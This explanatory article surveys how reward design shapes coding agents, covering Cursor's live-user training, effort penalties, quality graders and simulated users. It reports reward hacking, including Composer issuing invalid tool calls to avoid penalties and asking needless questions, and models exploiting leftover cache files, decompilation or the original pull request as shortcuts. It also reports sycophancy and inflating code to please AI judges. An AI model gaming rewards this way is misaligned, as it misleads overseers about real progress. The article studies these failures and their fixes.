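Companies can also train a model on the live signals they use to evaluate it, such as whether people keep its edits. Measures of brevity, code quality or the effort users spend answering questions can serve as rewards too. Changing the reward in this way tests whether there is a trade-off between usefulness and benchmark skill. There is one if the model improves at the newly rewarded behaviour but solves fewer tasks, whereas a steady resolve rate means the old reward simply didn't cover that behaviour. Two experiments point to the latter, since neither Zhu and colleagues' reward for small repairs nor Mehta and colleagues' rule against regressions lowered scores on other tests.

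### Cursor's real-time reinforcement learning

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In March 2026 they described a method in which people using the product supply the reward. It works in a cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users and records how they respond to its work.
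2. It collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, to catch any serious loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because Cursor expects a higher risk of overoptimisation if the model learns from reactions to an older version rather than to its current behaviour.

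In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error, and Cursor doesn't say whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. If 70% of edits had stayed before, the new share would be 71.6% or 72.3%, a modest gain either way. The tests before release should prevent a large drop in benchmark scores, but Cursor gives no scores from before and after, so it is unknown whether the resolve rate fell.

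### How Composer gamed its users' reactions

The training also taught Composer two ways to improve its reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose an edit the user keeps earns +1 and a rejected one earns −1. On a task Composer would get right 20% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so an invalid call, which earns 0, is better. On a task with an 80% success rate, a real attempt earns +0.6 on average, so an invalid call is worse. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

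Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never discouraged asking, even when the request was clear. The share of responses with edits started to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, but it hasn't published the new formula.

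Test-based training tends to make models ask too few questions, while training on what users do leads them to ask too many, because neither reward measures whether a question was necessary.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to succeed in live training because real users object to them, so each attempt becomes a bug report. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Their argument is plausible for failures that annoy users. But a user who gets a needless question may just answer it, and a model that avoids risky edits may even have a larger share of its edits kept. User reactions are therefore another proxy reward, and Cursor had to track the edit rate separately to see that this proxy had diverged from what users wanted.

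### Why reactions are hard to learn from

Most user reactions reveal little about how well a coding assistant did. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had a language model label 535,737 exchanges between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied people usually just move on to the next request.

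The team then trained one model to imitate all of the assistant's replies. It trained a second to make replies the engineers had approved of more likely and those they had rejected less likely, while still imitating the neutral ones. The second model resolved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for the first. On tasks that the models failed, an AI judge rated the second model's communication 26.5% higher and its efficiency 34.5% higher. The feedback evidently improved behaviour without reducing the resolve rate. However, the first model had imitated rejected replies as well as approved ones. The team also didn't compare either model with one trained on tests, so user feedback may still be a weaker reward than tests.

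When the team filtered the data more crudely, by ignoring all the rejected replies, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because replies that annoyed an engineer still contained a lot of useful work.

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a second model, called a critic, to make better use of sparse user feedback. The critic learns to recognise 24 features of an interaction and to predict the user's feedback where there is any. On SWE-bench tasks where the choice between eight attempts could make a difference, the critic's choices succeeded 15.9 percentage points more often than random ones. A critic like this could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

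Another difficulty is the delay before users respond. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but Cursor expects this to grow to several hours as agents take on longer jobs. The feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. Still, feedback given within a few hours can't reflect problems that a design causes three months later.

Users may also approve of whatever pleases them. OpenAI believes adding thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward helped make it sycophantic, and a coding model could similarly learn to sound confident about work that nobody has checked.

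Live training also requires a record of what people do with their code, which is often confidential. Customers who refuse to share this record don't influence the reward, so the model may adapt least to companies with the strictest confidentiality rules.

Few outsiders have tried to replicate Cursor's results. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the live training of Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. The RLinf team modified an editor plug-in to record whether a user accepts a suggestion within ten seconds, but it had too few users, so another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the suggestions instead. The score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. Because AI scores were used both to train the model and to measure the result, the experiment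 shows that the model learned to get higher scores from the AI judge, but not that it learned from users.

### Correcting one step in a long attempt

A single reward for a whole attempt barely changes because of one bad step among hundreds. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct the step itself. Suppose Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then solves the task anyway. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the bad call, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how likely Composer would be to choose each tool given the hint. If the wrong tool had a probability of 10% without the hint and 1% with it, training moves the 10% towards 1%. The update reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and applies only to that step. The usual reward still applies to the whole attempt.

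Cursor used this method to improve coding style and communication as well as to correct mistakes. It says that Composer 2.5 follows complex instructions more reliably than Composer 2 and is more pleasant to work with, but it doesn't report how much the hints contributed. Composer 2.5 also trained on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic ones, so comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of the hints.

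*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related method to programming-contest problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses another related method, which turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies.

A hint can only teach a model to do what it would already do if reminded, but that may be enough to fix some of the faults users complain about. For example, asking models to preserve existing code reduced over-editing in all 50 settings that Zhu and colleagues tested. Using that request as a hint during training might make smaller edits the default, though Cursor doesn't report having tried it.

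### What it costs to reward brevity

Composer 2's reward includes a penalty for effort, which Cursor defines as

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, an extra unit costs 0.5 when x is 3 and 0.1 when x is 99. The penalty therefore discourages dawdling on a small edit much more than on a long debugging job, where users expect to wait.

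Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalises faults such as leaving to-do items unfinished. It added further rewards when training produced odd habits, such as writing long trains of thought in code comments. Scores still rose, with Composer 2 reaching 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 65.9% for Composer 1.5. But Cursor reports no run without the penalties, so it is unclear whether the score would have risen further without them.

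In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on the same 640 tasks with several different rewards. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Issues resolved (%) | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 4.5 |
| GRPO, tests only | 37.4 | 6.8 |
| Training Efficient | 37.4 | 6.4 |
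| SlimSearcher | 37.6 | 6.3 |
| LASER | 33.2 | 3.4 |
| OTC-GRPO | 32.4 | 4.0 |
| HERO without its safeguards | 29.2 | 2.1 |
| HERO | 40.0 | 4.5 |

Training on tests alone raised the model's resolve rate but also increased its token use by half. This is a clear before-and-after case of training making a model more expensive to use because the reward did not include token use. Two existing methods for saving tokens, LASER and OTC-GRPO, brought token use below its original level but lost nearly all of the gain in resolve rate. Training Efficient and SlimSearcher kept the gain but saved few tokens.

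HERO, the researchers' own method, avoided this trade-off with two safeguards. It rewards efficiency only on tasks that the model already solves more than 60% of the time, and gives this reward more weight as the success rate approaches 100%. It also never gives a passing attempt a negative advantage or a failing attempt a positive one, so a quick failure can't outrank a slow success. Without these safeguards, the resolve rate fell below that of the untrained model.

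The pattern held for models with 9 and 35 billion parameters and on SWE-bench Multilingual. HERO's resolve rate was 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than GRPO's in all six comparisons, and HERO always used fewer tokens. The differences are small, but there is no sign that using fewer tokens hurt performance.

### Ranking the attempts that pass

Xiaomi used a similar principle to reward code quality. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, have an AI grader compare all attempts at a task. It reads the code, runs checks where necessary, and scores the passing attempts on their approach, precision, size, side effects and consistency with the project. Each passing attempt then gets a factor f between 0 and 1, and

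new advantage = old advantage × f / average f of the passing attempts

In the leap-year example, both fixes start with an advantage of +0.5, because this method subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the grader gives the 12-line fix a factor of 1 and marks the 90-line version as an unrequested rewrite, with a factor of 0.2, the average factor is 0.6 and the new advantages are +0.83 and +0.17. Xiaomi caps the adjustment, which changes them to +0.78 and +0.18. Training still reinforces the rewrite, but only about a fifth as strongly as the small fix.

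The researchers trained a 310-billion-parameter model with and without the grader. With tests alone, its pass rate on DeepSWE fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, as attempts grew longer and more hit the length limit. They stopped that run. With the grader, the model scored 62.2% at step 28 and later peaked at 63.4%. Its attempts at step 28 were also shorter, averaging 112 turns, compared with 132 with tests alone.

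Claude Opus 5, judging anonymised attempts at 30 tasks, gave the model trained with the grader 4.03 out of 5 for quality and the model trained only on tests 3.70. Quality therefore improved without reducing the pass rate. However, the models were compared after the tests-only run had already deteriorated, and the averages include failed attempts. Opus 5 also used the same criteria as the training grader, so maintainers might not see the same improvement.

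The results also depend on how the developer adds the quality score. When the researchers reduced the advantages of weaker passing attempts without increasing those of better ones, failures carried too much weight in the updates. The pass rate at step 28 was 56.2%, and attempts used 36% more tokens than with the full method.

Models can also game a grader. When the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages, AI judges that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher marks to longer code, so the model's code kept getting longer. Training with a judge that clicked through the pages in a live browser avoided this problem and led to better scores on unfamiliar tasks. The team had found that the judges without a browser ranked eight models much as people did but matched people's verdicts in only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons, which is a weakness because training depends on comparing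 individual attempts. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends tests as the main reward for resolving issues and other signals only as a supplement.

### When a lower score means a better model

The Qwen Team also changed the reward to discourage shortcuts. During reinforcement learning, a monitor checked each attempt for suspicious steps, such as looking up the original pull request, and training penalised those steps. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. The table gives averages for three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row adds the two above it.

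| Share of attempts | Tests only (%) | Tests and monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| All passes | 68.8 | 61.1 |

The ordinary benchmark score fell by almost 8 points, while the share of attempts that passed without a known shortcut rose by 20 points. A company that looked only at the benchmark score would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse.

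In the run without a monitor, the share of clean passes dropped sharply late in training while the total stayed high. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with learned rewards instead of executed tests. The drop doesn't prove that the model had lost the ability to fix bugs, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. What counts as clean also depends on the monitor, so any shortcut missing from its list would inflate the 60.5%.

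Such lists need constant updating. Cursor created training tasks for Composer 2.5 by deleting a feature from a working project and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor discovered both with AI monitoring tools.

### Simulated users in training

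A developer that can't train on live users can use a language model to simulate them. An early example is CollabLLM, by Wu and colleagues. *SWE-Together* describes it as using a simulated user to estimate how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, then rewarding the reply based on that estimate.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, applied the idea to code. They made issue descriptions vague and gave each simulated user a preference about how the model should interact, such as asking questions only at the start. The reward for an attempt was

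reward = task success + question score + preference score

The question score is +0.05 if the user can answer every question easily. Each question that the user has to think about but can't answer subtracts 0.1, and each one that would require the user to do research subtracts 0.5. The preference score works similarly. If the model solves a task and respects the user's preference, but asks two easy questions and one that the user would have to read the code to answer, the reward is 1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If it had looked up that answer itself, the reward would have been 1.10, which the training caps at 1.

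The main task was to find the functions that needed changing rather than to write the patch, which saved computation. The table shows results for a 36-billion-parameter model on vague versions of SWE-bench Verified issues.

| Reward | Accuracy in finding functions (F1, %) | Sessions with little effort for the user (%) | Sessions that respected the user's preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
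| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three parts | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding all three parts lowered task success by half a point but greatly improved the other two measures. The row for task success alone is just as relevant to the complaint about coding models. With that reward, reinforcement learning made the model much better at the task, but the model respected users' preferences less often than before training, so a skill the reward left out declined in absolute terms. This evidence is limited because the users were simulated and the preference score covers only sessions in which the model asked something.

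There was a slight trade-off between the two user-centred goals. When the researchers dropped the preference score from the reward, the share of low-effort sessions rose further, to 87.2%, but the model followed user preferences only 47.3% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also report that real users were more satisfied with the trained agents in coding tasks. Testing with real users is important because simulated users can behave differently. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) warns that models told to act like a person all behave alike and cooperate too readily. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) cites evidence that even simulators built from real users' data can differ from those users in how they interact and where they fail.

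Making the simulated users less helpful doesn't necessarily solve this. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varied how much of each user's reply reached the model during training. None of the schedules that withheld information prepared the model for uncommunicative users better than training with forthcoming users did.
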